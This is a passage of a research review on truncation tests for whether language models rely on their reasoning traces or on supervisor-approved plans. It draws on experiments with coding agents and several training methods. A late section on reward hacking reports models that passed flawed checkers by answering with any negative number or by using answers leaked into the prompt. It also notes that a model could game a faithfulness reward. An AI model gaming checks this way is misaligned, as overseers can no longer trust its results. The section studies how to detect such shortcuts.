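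The inserted mistakes show that an answer can depend on a decomposition in more than one way. Decompositions written in one context were almost as sensitive to these mistakes as those with separate contexts, but hardly more sensitive to cuts than ordinary reasoning. Xin's largest model showed the same pattern on the two-swap problems. A wrong subanswer can therefore do harm even where a missing one would make no difference.

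The conditions also differed in several other ways, including where the reasoning appeared. In the two one-context methods, it was in the model's own reply, and the user then asked for the answer. With separate contexts, the subquestions and subanswers were in the user's message, next to the question. A model trained to be helpful to users may give more weight to text that seems to come from a user. This matters for approved plans, which also reach the executor from outside. An experimenter could test for this effect by pasting a one-context decomposition into the user's message and truncating it there.

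The examples in the prompts may also have affected the results. All the methods used the same 14 example questions, but the experimenters had chosen them for factored decomposition. That method also had separate instructions and examples for the final step, which showed the model how to use a list of subanswers to choose an answer.

The subanswers may also have been worse. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that could not be answered without the original question, then repeated it without fixing it. Occasionally the subanswers supported more than one choice. If a poor subanswer leads the model to a different final answer from the one it gives without any text, the sensitivity score goes up. Some of the extra dependence may therefore be on errors, which would fit the lower accuracy. This is still dependence, but a supervisor gains little from it when the executor is relying on a wrong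 figure.

Every cut removed a subquestion and its answer together, so the 20.5 isn't a score for a bare plan. Cutting the second pair from the example removes both the instruction to look up Paramore and the year 2004. Deleting only the subquestion and leaving "Paramore was formed in 2004" probably wouldn't have changed the answer. Keeping both subquestions and deleting both dates would have forced the model to find the dates itself, like an executor that has just received a plan.

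To isolate the plan's effect, an experimenter would have to shorten the list of subquestions before the model answers any of them, let it answer the ones that remain, and then ask for the final answer. In factored decomposition, the model updates its list after every round, so it could put the missing subquestions back and spoil the test.

### Removing the plan from coding agents

Liu and colleagues studied plans that came from outside the model and contained no results. They analyzed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software, with eight versions of its plan. Some versions added or reordered phases, but only those that just removed something are relevant to truncation. The main experiment used 497 issues (real bug reports and feature requests) from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

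The standard plan is in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the task. It has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. Liu and colleagues removed either the whole plan, just the reproduction phase, or just the validation phase. Validation comes last, so removing it cuts the plan after three of its four phases. Removing the whole plan corresponds to the cut at 0% and left the agent with only the request to change the code to meet the requirements in the issue.

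| Model | No plan | Plan without reproduction | Plan without validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | Mostly kept the standard order; slightly fewer issues resolved | Reproduced the bug less consistently than with no plan; notably fewer resolved | Smaller loss than without reproduction |
| GPT-5 mini | Kept part of the standard order; slightly fewer resolved | Reproduced the bug less consistently than with no plan; notably fewer resolved | Large loss |
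| DeepSeek-V3 | Mostly navigated and patched; larger loss | Seldom reproduced the bug; fewer resolved | Slight loss |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mostly navigated and patched; largest loss | Many runs failed on malformed commands; large loss | Most runs ended early for the same reason; lowest success of the four |

These results show that a model can follow a plan closely without depending on it much. Devstral-small carried out the standard phases in order more reliably than the other models, but removing the plan hurt it little because it went through much the same phases by default. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least and was hurt most by its removal. A supervisor who only compared the logs with the plan would have wrongly concluded that the plan mattered most to Devstral-small.

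The plan could also hurt performance. Without it, each model resolved some issues it had failed to resolve with the standard plan, from 11 for DeepSeek-R1 to 34 for GPT-5 mini. Between 4 and 16 per model remained when Liu and colleagues counted only issues with consistent outcomes under the standard plan. In these cases, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test, and the agent then kept patching the code but failed to pass it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues caution that the model may have memorized some of these patches during training.

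The most surprising result for truncation is that Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced the bug more consistently with no plan than with a plan that lacked only the reproduction phase. Both models tend to reproduce bugs without being told to, though GPT-5 mini often skips this step on easy issues. The plan with the other three phases apparently made them do so less often, and both resolved fewer issues with it than with no plan. However, the analysis counted a new test as reproduction only if it came before the first change to the code, so an agent that merely wrote its test later would appear to have skipped the phase.

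The interpretation also depends on whether the shortened prompt omitted the reproduction phase or prohibited it. Liu and colleagues say that they removed the phase, not that they forbade it, and they call the result an incomplete plan. This description favors omission but doesn't settle the question, because they write the shortened plan as ⟨N, ¬R, P, V⟩, where ¬R could mean a missing step or a forbidden one. If the prompt only left the phase out, the agents treated the omission somewhat like an order to skip it. If the prompt told them not to reproduce the bug, they partly obeyed, and the result has little bearing on truncation, which leaves steps out without forbidding them.

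Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more damage than no plan. If that holds generally, the truncation curve for a plan may fall before it rises, because an executor's behavior can differ more from its full-plan behavior when it has half the plan than when it has none. For reasoning traces, Lanham and colleagues could use the answer given without any reasoning text as a substitute that takes less compute than the full test. For a plan, that shortcut could miss the most harmful cuts.

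The evidence for this conclusion is weaker for DeepSeek-R1 than for the other models. Without the reproduction phase, it wrote commands as plain text instead of in the required format in 349 cases, causing repeated errors that ended the runs. But the same fault appeared in 413 cases when Liu and colleagues only added a closing summary to the plan. The model seems to have reacted to any change in the prompt, so its losses are weak evidence of the missing phase's value. As with forced answers, the tester has to count broken runs separately from runs that ended differently.

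Outcomes also differed considerably when Liu and colleagues ran the same standard plan three times. GPT-5 mini had the same outcome (resolved or unresolved) in all three runs on 401 of the 497 issues, and DeepSeek-R1 on only 287. When three yes-or-no outcomes disagree, one of the three pairs still matches, so two runs with the full plan would agree on about 87% of issues for GPT-5 mini and 72% for DeepSeek-R1. If cutting the plan left DeepSeek-R1 with the same outcome on 72% of issues, the cut would have had no measurable effect.

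### An illustrative test for a six-step plan

Liu and colleagues tested the standard plan at zero, three and four steps, but not at one or two. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cut decompositions at successive points, but removed results along with subquestions. Oota and colleagues gave executors complete plans and checked whether the actions followed them. None of these experiments, or those on reasoning traces, involved cutting an approved plan at successive points.

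The finance director's plan, with invented figures, can illustrate how such a test might work. Suppose the company's audited net debt is $420 million, the loan agreement forbids dividends when debt exceeds four times earnings, and no exception applies this year. Earnings as the agreement defines them are $100 million, so the ratio is 4.2 and the correct answer is "no". The annual report highlights a more flattering earnings figure of $120 million, which gives a ratio of 3.5 and a wrong "yes".

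The tester prepares seven versions of the plan, with zero to six steps, and runs each version 20 times under each of two instructions, for 280 runs. With replanning off, the executor carries out the listed steps, opens no other documents, and then answers. With replanning on, it may add steps. The tester also runs the full plan another 20 times under each instruction and takes the most common answer as the reference, which brings the total to 320 runs.

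Suppose the reference answer is "no" under both instructions, and the runs turn out as follows.

| Steps kept | Last step kept | "No", replanning off | "No", replanning on | Used the agreement's earnings, replanning on | Checked exceptions, replanning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 70% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | Find the clause | 65% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | Take audited net debt | 65% | 35% | 30% | 25% |
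| 3 | Take earnings as defined | 90% | 95% | 100% | 20% |
| 4 | Divide debt by earnings | 95% | 95% | 100% | 15% |
| 5 | Check for exceptions | 95% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | Compare with the limit | 95% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The answer depends mainly on the third step. With replanning on, the executor adds its own earnings step when the plan lacks one, but it often picks the flattering figure. It divides the two numbers and compares the ratio with the limit even when the plan doesn't tell it to, so cutting those instructions makes almost no difference.

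With no plan, the executor gives the approved answer more often when it can't replan, because it guesses "no" from the wording of the question. An executor that does the calculation may use the wrong earnings. Letting a model continue from a partial reasoning trace tends to flatten the curve, but replanning could make a plan's curve steeper in cases like this one.

Removing the fifth step changed the executor's actions but not its answer, so a tester who scored only the answers would think this step was useless too. With no plan, the executor checked for exceptions in 60% of runs, but with a four-step plan it did so in only 15%, much as the coding agents reproduced bugs less often when the plan left that phase out. The answer stayed the same only because no exception applied. In a year when one does, an executor with the four-step plan would usually miss it.

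With 20 runs, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the fall from 50% to 35% in the replanning column could be chance. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the rise from 35% to 95% or for the fall in exception checks from 60% to 15%.

### Scoring the actions and choosing the instructions

To score actions, the tester needs a rule for recognizing each step in the log. Oota and colleagues use a program that matches the steps of a plan to the executor's actions. It counts the plan's structure as preserved only if every step it can score appears in the right order, though other actions may come in between. In their experiments, the same model wrote the plan and carried it out, and it often failed this check even with the complete plan in its prompt. For plans of six or seven steps, the share of runs that passed ranged from 4% for Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench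 Verified to 64% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites.

An all-or-nothing score of this kind would be low even with the full plan, which leaves little room to detect the effect of a cut. It is more informative to score each step separately, by recording how often the executor carries out each of the six steps at each cut and comparing those rates with the rates under the full plan. If the executor usually skips a step even when the plan contains it, cutting that step can hardly change how often it occurs, but may still affect the outcome. For example, DeepSeek-V3 tended to skip reproduction under the standard plan, yet resolved fewer issues when the plan lacked that phase.

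Oota and colleagues also built executors that could be used for the two instructions. One follows a fixed plan, and another revises the remaining steps after each observation. Both build the plan's structure into the program that controls the model. Success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, rose from 48% to 92% when programs of this kind replaced a plan that was only in the prompt. A test with such an executor would therefore show the director little about one that only receives her plan as text, so she should test the arrangement she intends to use.

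She would probably send the plan without saying whether the executor may add steps. A third condition should therefore use a prompt that contains the shortened plan but neither permits nor forbids replanning. If exception checks are as rare in this condition as when the prompt forbids extra steps, the executor treats omissions as prohibitions. If they are as common as when replanning is allowed, it treats the plan as a minimum. This condition would distinguish between the two possible readings of the coding-agent result. It would add 160 runs, including 20 reference runs of its own.

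Truncating a plan removes a step together with everything after it. A plan cut after the fourth step lacks both the exception check and the comparison with the limit, so the cut alone can't show which omission changed the executor's behavior. To find out, the tester can delete only the fifth step. If the executor then checks for exceptions as rarely as it did with the four-step plan, the missing fifth step is enough to explain the change. If it checks more often, the missing sixth step also contributed to the change, perhaps because an executor that has to compare the ratio with the limit rereads the clause and finds the exceptions listed there.

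## How training changes the curve

Training that rewards only correct results doesn't require a model to use its written reasoning. Whether this training makes answers depend less on the reasoning varies by task. Several newer training methods change the truncation curve more directly. Some make answers more sensitive to cuts, and one is meant to make them less sensitive. All the experiments cut reasoning traces or explanations that a model had written.

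### Rewarding only correct results

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles whose answers a program can check. The model practiced on 20,000 examples of each task, writing a trace of up to 1,024 tokens and then an answer for each example. The training used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and the reward depended only on the answer.

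The paper measures dependence with a truncation score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). The experimenters keep the first *k* of a trace's *T* tokens, force an answer, and record pₖ, the probability of the answer that the model gave after the full trace. They compare each pₖ with p_T, the probability after all *T* tokens, and average the results:

CIR = (1/T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, a cut that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6 scores 0.06, and a drop from 0.9 to 0.1 scores 0.37.

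CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training and ended below 0.1 on 18. Some of those 18 may have started low, because tasks that began with a low CIR rarely improved. The paper interprets scores close to zero as a sign that the model had effectively chosen its answer before writing. A score just under 0.1 is weaker evidence of this. If every cut lowered the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the CIR would be only 0.06, although the trace would clearly matter.

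The paper attributes this to the model being able to learn many of these tasks without written reasoning. To check this, the experimenters trained separate copies of the model to answer immediately. They also scored whether another model could work out the answer from the trace alone. On tasks where both this score and CIR ended below 0.15, the copies that wrote traces were on average 5 percentage points less accurate than the copies that answered immediately. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. In a further run with Llama 3.2-3B, the trace for a number-placement puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", a placeholder from the prompt template.

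But reasoning could still have helped on some of these tasks. The experimenters took eight tasks with scores near zero and first trained the model to imitate traces written by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They then trained it on outcomes, and by the end CIR had reached about 0.4 with 64 traces, compared with 0.05 without the imitation stage. Accuracy leveled off at around 30% without the traces and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Apparently, the model trained without traces had found a shortcut that sometimes worked, and rewarding correct answers did not lead it to the better method.

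CIR rose on other tasks, including geometry, power functions and countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target). In the geometry traces, the model began to write out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines cross. In an appendix, CIR falls on the same geometry task for the same model, but that appendix otherwise covers different models, so this may be a labeling error. On the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and accuracy from 11% to 56%.

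The paper concludes that outcome-based training reliably raises CIR only when accuracy improves by more than 50 points. That threshold can't be exact, since accuracy on the MATH problems rose by 45 points, and the correlation between the changes in accuracy and CIR across the 40 tasks was only 0.17. Whether the model needs written steps to do well is a more useful distinction. In the box-swap puzzle, too, models kept using the written steps on problems they couldn't solve without them.

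A larger model also became less sensitive to cuts when its training rewarded only correct answers. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, and its average area over the curve (AOC) fell from 0.429 to 0.389. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness often declined during similar training of models that take images as well as text, though that result doesn't come from truncation.

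### Rewarding traces that other models can continue

Sivakumaran and colleagues were testing an alternative called REMUL, short for Reasoning Execution by Multiple Listeners. One model, the speaker, writes a trace and an answer. The experimenters cut the trace at 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and give each part to three other models, the listeners, which continue the reasoning to an answer of their own. The speaker earns a point each time a listener reaches the speaker's answer:

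reward = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[aᵢⱼ = a]

Here *a* is the speaker's answer and aᵢⱼ is listener *i*'s answer after cut *j*. The highest possible reward is 9. A wrong answer gets the same reward as a correct one if the listeners agree with it, so a second stage trains the speaker on correct answers without directly training the text of the trace.

The speakers, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, were trained on 1,250 questions. The table gives Qwen3-14B's AOC on difficult mixed reasoning questions (BIG-Bench Extra Hard), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), murder mysteries (MuSR) and formal logic (FOLIO).

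| Training | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | ZebraLogic | MuSR | FOLIO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0.580 | 0.520 | 0.332 | 0.284 | 0.429 |
| Correct answers only | 0.518 | 0.474 | 0.317 | 0.247 | 0.389 |
| Listener agreement only | 0.665 | 0.587 | 0.330 | 0.350 | 0.483 |
| REMUL (both stages) | 0.626 | 0.566 | 0.325 | 0.332 | 0.462 |

Rewarding listener agreement alone raised the AOC most but lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by an average of 3.2 points. Adding the second stage brought accuracy to 1.8 points above the original model's. Combining both aims in a single reward didn't work, because accuracy usually fell and the average AOC stayed at 0.428.

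For these AOC values, Sivakumaran and colleagues define the curve by accuracy at each cut, whereas the 2023 experiment used agreement with the full-text answer. Their short definition must leave out some rescaling or selection of questions. On ZebraLogic, an AOC of 0.520 over a plain accuracy curve would require an average accuracy of 48% across the cuts, but the original model answered only 32.6% of questions correctly with its full trace.

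REMUL raised the AOC, which is surprising because rewarding traces that lead to the same answer from a quarter of the text might be expected to flatten the curve. However, listeners can continue reasoning from the partial trace, whereas the AOC is calculated from forced answers. A trace that opens with a clear method gives a listener a way to continue without containing a result that the speaker could give immediately.

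After training, the traces also contained fewer backtracking phrases such as "Wait", and they became shorter on three of the four benchmarks. With less rechecking at the end, the answer settles later as a share of the trace, which raises the AOC. MuSR fits this explanation, since it was the only benchmark where traces became longer and the only one where REMUL's AOC fell. But the changes in length were small, so they may explain little of the result.

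Of these methods, REMUL is the most like the approved-plan arrangement, because a listener works from text that another model wrote. But the training changes the speaker, so in the finance director's case it would teach the planner to write plans that executors can follow to the same conclusion, without teaching her executor to follow them.

### Training on altered steps

LIFT, a method from Swaroop and colleagues, trains a model to respond to the text in its context. They replace one step of the model's own trace with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue, and measure how much the log-probability of the original answer drops. A drop below 0.5 usually means the model ignored or corrected the change, and a drop above 8 usually means the text became incoherent, so they keep only the traces in between.

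The model trains on the text that follows the replaced step, with more weight on higher-scoring traces. To preserve accuracy, the experimenters also add the correct answer to traces that score high enough. They used 1,000 questions for each of three models.

None of this training involves cutting a trace, so truncation is a partly independent check. The table shows how much cutting the trace lowers the answer's log-probability on average, first for a comparison model and then for the LIFT model. SVAMP is a set of simple arithmetic word problems.

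| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.95 → 5.32 | 2.91 → 4.55 | 0.21 → 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.47 → 4.66 | 1.93 → 3.95 | 0.15 → 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.54 → 3.87 | 1.54 → 3.16 | 0.15 → 0.48 |

The drop grew in all nine comparisons, which is good evidence that the effect isn't confined to replaced steps. The size of the effect is harder to judge because Swaroop and colleagues didn't compare against the original models, but against versions they had trained on 3,000 questions with final answers and no reasoning. That training could have made the comparison models less dependent on their traces, in which case the table overstates LIFT's effect.

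They report no significant change in accuracy. However, on GSM8K, the comparison version of Mistral-7B scored 50% (±5 points) and the version trained with LIFT scored 41% (±2 points), and these ranges don't overlap. LIFT also needs the correct answers in its training data. Without them, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K was 39%, compared with 87% under the standard settings.

One example raises a further doubt about what the model learned. Qwen3-4B was asked whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a fast style of dance music, at a funeral. Before LIFT, replacing any step of its trace had no effect on its answer, "True", but after LIFT, replacing a step made that answer about 20 times less likely. The model had not needed the steps to answer correctly, yet after training an irrelevant fact could make it less likely to do so. The finance director wants an executor that responds when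 she changes a step, but doesn't want a misprint in the plan to change the answer to an easy question.

### Training a model to answer from part of a trace

Cost is the reason for training in the opposite direction, since long traces are expensive to generate. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, start with two identical copies of a reasoning model. The teacher copy stays fixed, writes a full trace *r* for question *x*, and gives an answer *y*. The student copy receives only the beginning of that trace, r̄, which ends at a random point. Training reduces the difference between their answers:

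loss = KL( p_teacher(y | x, r) ‖ p_student(y | x, r̄) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the teacher's and the student's answer probabilities. The loss includes only the answer tokens, and the method uses no answer key. If training succeeded completely, the student would give the teacher's answer wherever the plan was cut, so its truncation curve would be flat.

Silvestri and Cetin trained five models with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They tested each model by letting it write its own trace up to a token limit and then forcing it to answer. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on GSM8K after training on questions from the same benchmark. The share columns compare each limit with the average length of a trace that led to a correct answer, which fell from 783 tokens to 247.

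| Token limit | Original accuracy | Limit as share of average trace | Accuracy after training | Limit as share of average trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19.0% | 4% | 22.7% | 13% |
| 128 | 26.3% | 16% | 63.5% | 52% |
| 256 | 54.7% | 33% | 86.3% | Over 100% |
| 512 | 83.2% | 65% | 92.1% | Over 100% |
| 8,192 | 94.5% | Over 100% | 93.6% | Over 100% |

At a limit of 256 tokens, the trained model was far more accurate, but by then it had usually finished its trace, while the original model was typically a third of the way through. When the models were cut off at similar fractions of their average trace lengths, the advantage disappeared. The trained model got 22.7% right at 13%, and the original got 26.3% right at 16%. This comparison is rough because individual traces vary in length, but there is no sign in it that the truncation curve for GSM8K became flatter. Most of the gain seems to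 come from reaching the answer in fewer tokens.

On countdown, the model did learn to answer from very little text. At about 5% of the average trace length, training raised accuracy from 13% to 27%. At around 20%, though, accuracy fell from 44% to 35%.

The forced answers could be up to 200 tokens long, which is most of the length of the trained model's average GSM8K trace, so some models may have continued reasoning inside the answer. On Dolci, a collection of harder mathematics problems, training on problems of the same kind lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy at the highest limit from 34.2% to 24.2%.

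### Comparing models after different training

These results can't be put on one scale. CIR compares probabilities, REMUL's AOC is based on accuracy, LIFT uses a logarithmic score with no upper limit, and the self-distillation experiment counts correct answers at fixed token limits. Recalculating everything as same-answer rates would solve only part of the problem, because training changes the traces, including their length, as well as how the model uses them.

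The same curve shape can also have different causes depending on how the model was trained. If self-distillation flattens a curve, the model has learned to produce its usual answer from less text, but the flatter curve is weak evidence about whether the model needed the rest before training. Training can also steepen a curve without improving the reasoning. One version of the outcome-reward experiment added CIR to the reward for a correct answer, which raised CIR with little change in accuracy. However, a model could earn the same reward by giving its answer a low probability until the trace ends, whatever the trace contains.

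The experimenters found more concrete steps and calculations in the traces after this training, which makes such a trick less likely but doesn't rule it out. Swaroop and colleagues raise a similar concern about LIFT, warning that a model could "appear more faithful than it is". A truncation score is most informative when the training didn't target it or anything close to it.

To find out what training did to a model, a tester can cut the traces from the original and trained models and have each model answer from both sets. If the two models' curves differ on the same traces, training changed how the model answers from a trace. If the curves differ only between the two sets of traces, training changed what the model writes. The same method would work for an executor before and after an update, with both versions given the same plan from the director.

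### Truncation as an audit for shortcuts

A model can also get its reward by exploiting a fault in how its trainers check answers, which is called reward hacking. The trace sometimes describes the exploit openly, but Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, address cases in which it looks like an honest solution. Their test, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), is based on the assumption that exploiting a fault takes less reasoning than solving the problem, so a model that cheats should be able to pass the check after a small part of its trace.

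To calculate the TRACE score, the experimenters cut a trace at several percentages of its length, force an answer at each cut, and take the area under the curve of average reward. A high score means the model could pass early, whereas a high AOC in the 2023 experiment meant the answer depended on later text.

Measuring the reward instead of the same-answer rate matters when many different answers exploit the same fault in the checker. In one set-up, the checker accepted the correct answer or any negative number. A model trained with this checker worked through a problem about arranging books, reached 115,200, and then answered −115,200. If its forced answers at earlier cuts were −12 and −480, they would differ from the final answer, and a same-answer test would suggest that the answer depends strongly on the trace, whereas TRACE would record that all of them passed.

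In another set-up, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on such prompts, then compared TRACE with a 72-billion-parameter model that read the traces to look for cheating. They scored both with F1, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of cheating caught, and has a maximum of 1. TRACE came close to 1.0, while the reading model leveled off near 0.7. On programming problems with a leaked solution, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter reader scored below 0.1.

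Wang and colleagues use a model's average TRACE score before training as the threshold for deciding whether it passes suspiciously early. In their experiments, models trained without a loophole stayed near this threshold, while the score rose sharply once a model began to cheat. The threshold could still raise false alarms, because a model that honestly becomes much better at a task may also pass earlier. Self-distillation on partial traces rewards passing earlier. TRACE also requires written reasoning to truncate, so the team had to leave out a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat on programming problems without writing any.

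Cutting the trace does not remove a shortcut that is in the prompt. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, tested this on a version of Qwen2.5-3B acting as a mathematics tutor. The model wrote explanations for 1,000 GSM8K problems, once from the question alone and once with a private note containing the correct answer. The researchers truncated the explanations written with the note and tested them first with the note still in the prompt and then with it removed, which they call masking.

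| Explanation written with | Prompt during the test | Correct with no explanation | Correct after 10% | Median TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Question only | 11.6% | 11.3% | 0.375 |
| Question and note | Question and note | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.900 |
| Question and note | Question only | 11.6% | 12.6% | 0.375 |

The score uses cuts starting at 10%, so its maximum is 0.900. With the note visible, the explanations seemed to contain the answer from the beginning. Once the experimenters removed the note, the same text gave almost the same early results as explanations written without the note, so the early answers had come from the note.

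Even with the note visible, an early correct answer shows only that the tutor could state the answer, not that it used the note when writing the explanation. Its full explanations ended correctly in 89.1% of cases, so roughly a tenth reached a different answer even though the correct one was in the prompt. To test whether the note influenced the tutor, Shen and colleagues replaced the note's number with a wrong one. Accuracy fell to 61.3%, compared with 78.2% without a note, and 272 of the 387 incorrect replies gave the planted number. The note clearly affected many answers, but the tutor still solved most of the problems correctly.

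The experiment used one small model and an openly labeled answer. In Wang and colleagues' setup, a model trained without the loophole could also see the disguised problem number, but it did not pass early. The high scores after training with the loophole therefore reflect a learned shortcut, not just access to the answer, though they don't show that the trace contained the answer.

The finance director could face the same problem if her executor's prompt includes last year's memo, which concluded that the company couldn't pay a dividend. The executor might answer "no" after every cut because of the memo. Removing the memo and retesting the same cut traces would show whether the traces themselves lead to that answer. Changing the memo's conclusion to "yes" without changing the plan would show whether the executor follows the memo.

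## What a flat curve does and does not show

When a model gives the same answer after a cut, the result shows only that the model did not need the missing text to give that answer when asked in that way. It does not show that the model did not use the text. Lanham and colleagues draw this stronger conclusion about reasoning traces. If a model has stopped updating its answer as further steps arrive, they write, "it stands to reason that the produced reasoning is post-hoc". A supervisor might reason the same way about an approved plan.

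Concluding that the model didn't use the missing text, rather than just didn't need it, requires further assumptions. The forced answer must be the one the model would have given without that text, not one it gives after rebuilding it. The score must detect every influence the text had, even one too weak to change the chosen answer, and a result averaged over many questions must hold for each of them. We must also assume that a text can't have influenced an answer the model would have given anyway, which is false whenever a model has two ways to reach the same answer.

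### Used but not needed

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains the problem with a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and it shatters. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so removing one thrower at a time would suggest that neither broke it. In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's matters only if she doesn't throw.

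Mueller discusses experiments that switch off parts of a neural network. Researchers have found preemption in these experiments, where some components take over when others stop working. He adds that nobody has yet demonstrated fully redundant simultaneous causes in large language models, and that causes there more often add up, so removing one has a measurable effect. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the general point that an intervention can leave a model's behavior unchanged even though the part it altered had a causal role. Testing a plan by deleting it has the same weakness, even though a plan is not a network component.

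Suppose a bank has 100 dividend questions like the finance director's, each with its own approved six-step plan. When the plan is in the prompt, the executor takes its answer from the plan's steps in all 100 cases. Without the plan, it uses its own method and reaches the same answer in 90, so the no-text baseline is 90%. If agreement never falls below that level at any cut, the area over the curve (AOC) is at most 0.10. With six steps and the trapezoid rule, the limit is 0.10 × (1 − 1/12), or about 0.09. That lies between the 2023 scores for traces on OpenBookQA (0.07) and TruthfulQA (0.11), and most readers would call the curve flat, even though the executor used the plan in every case.

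The agreement condition matters because a truncated plan can mislead an executor more than no plan does, which would push the curve below the baseline.

Changing the plan's content gives a very different result. The tester alters one instruction in each plan so that following it leads to the opposite answer. For one company, the altered instruction might be to take earnings from the front of the annual report instead of using the agreement's definition. The executor in the example now changes all 100 answers. Another executor might use the plan only when it can't answer without it.

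| Executor | Same answer with no plan | Answer changes when the plan is altered |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the plan every time | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Consults the plan only when it can't answer unaided | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

These two executors can have identical truncation curves, but a supervisor's corrections would affect every answer from one and only a tenth of the answers from the other.

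*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of the same problem. A toy model copies its input, 0 or 1, to its output along two pathways, and the output is 1 if either pathway carries a 1. Switching off one pathway doesn't change the output when the input is 1, but forcing that pathway to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, showing that the pathway is connected. Mueller likewise recommends, for networks in general, activating a component where it was inactive as well as removing it where it was active. For a plan, this means inserting an instruction that the executor wouldn't have chosen on its own.

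### Removing text and changing it

The two paths that Jia and colleagues describe, through the trace (P → C → A) and straight from the prompt (P → A), make the distinction exact. An approved plan is itself part of the prompt, so in that case let C be the plan and P everything else. If *f*(P, C) is the answer the model gives, there are two comparisons to make:

- Removing the text compares *f*(P, C) with *f*(P, ∅), where ∅ means no text.
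- Changing the text compares *f*(P, C) with *f*(P, C′), where C′ is an altered version.

If removing C leaves the answer unchanged, the model can reach that answer by the direct path alone. It may still use C when C is present, and only the comparison with C′ tests whether the content of C affects the answer in that case.

A measure used by Jia and colleagues shows how removing a trace can mislead. It compares a model's answer probabilities with and without access to its trace, much like a no-text baseline measured in probabilities. They applied it to GPQA science questions on which adding a hint to the prompt had changed the model's answer. Four other language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence, and found that Qwen3-8B's traces did in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%. Hiding the trace made less difference to Qwen3-8B's answer probabilities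 than to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's, although Jia and colleagues had expected it to make more, since Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint more often.

They attribute this to a bias in the measure but don't identify its source. One plausible source is that the hint stayed in the prompt. A model that writes that it is choosing (C) because of the hint can still use the hint to choose (C) after the trace is removed, so its honest trace appears not to affect the answer. However, the comparison involves only two models, and acknowledging a hint isn't the same as depending on the trace.

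Jia and colleagues also tested both paths by changing the value of a hint, once in the prompt and once in the trace. If these changes shift the answer probabilities by K_P and K_C, the score is

(K_C − K_P) / (K_C + K_P)

The score is positive when the trace has more influence and negative when the prompt does. For example, shifts of 0.3 for the trace and 0.1 for the prompt give a score of 0.5. A small Gemma model was trained on arithmetic problems with hints, three quarters of which were correct. When training rewarded only correct answers, the score became increasingly negative, so the answer came to depend more on the hint in the prompt than on the copy of it in the trace.

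The 2023 experiment offers some evidence that models use traces they don't need. Lanham and colleagues measured a higher AOC on all eight tasks when they inserted a mistake into the trace than when they truncated it. The AOC was 0.21 with mistakes and 0.12 with truncation on MMLU, 0.15 and 0.07 on OpenBookQA, and 0.07 and 0.02 on ARC Easy. In one version of the television problem, the inserted mistake replaced 24% with 20%. The model then arrived at 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%, although the correct choice of 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. Some of the difference between the two tests may be noise, because the model rewrote the rest of its trace after each mistake, and a new trace can end differently by chance.

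An answer that stays the same after a step is altered is ambiguous too. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, changed one step of its trace, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The model's final answer was wrong in 3.9% of runs on GSM8K's grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on the difficult reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. They argue that if the model recovers the correct answer, the written trace didn't determine it. But some recoveries began with the model pointing out the error, which required reading the altered step.

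Jia and Mu try to separate these self-corrections from "silent bypass", in which the model ignores the change, but the two are hard to tell apart. Silent bypass made up from 4% to 89% of the runs without a wrong answer, depending on how they instructed the language model that sorted the runs. Their count of wrong answers doesn't have this problem, so it is more reliable.

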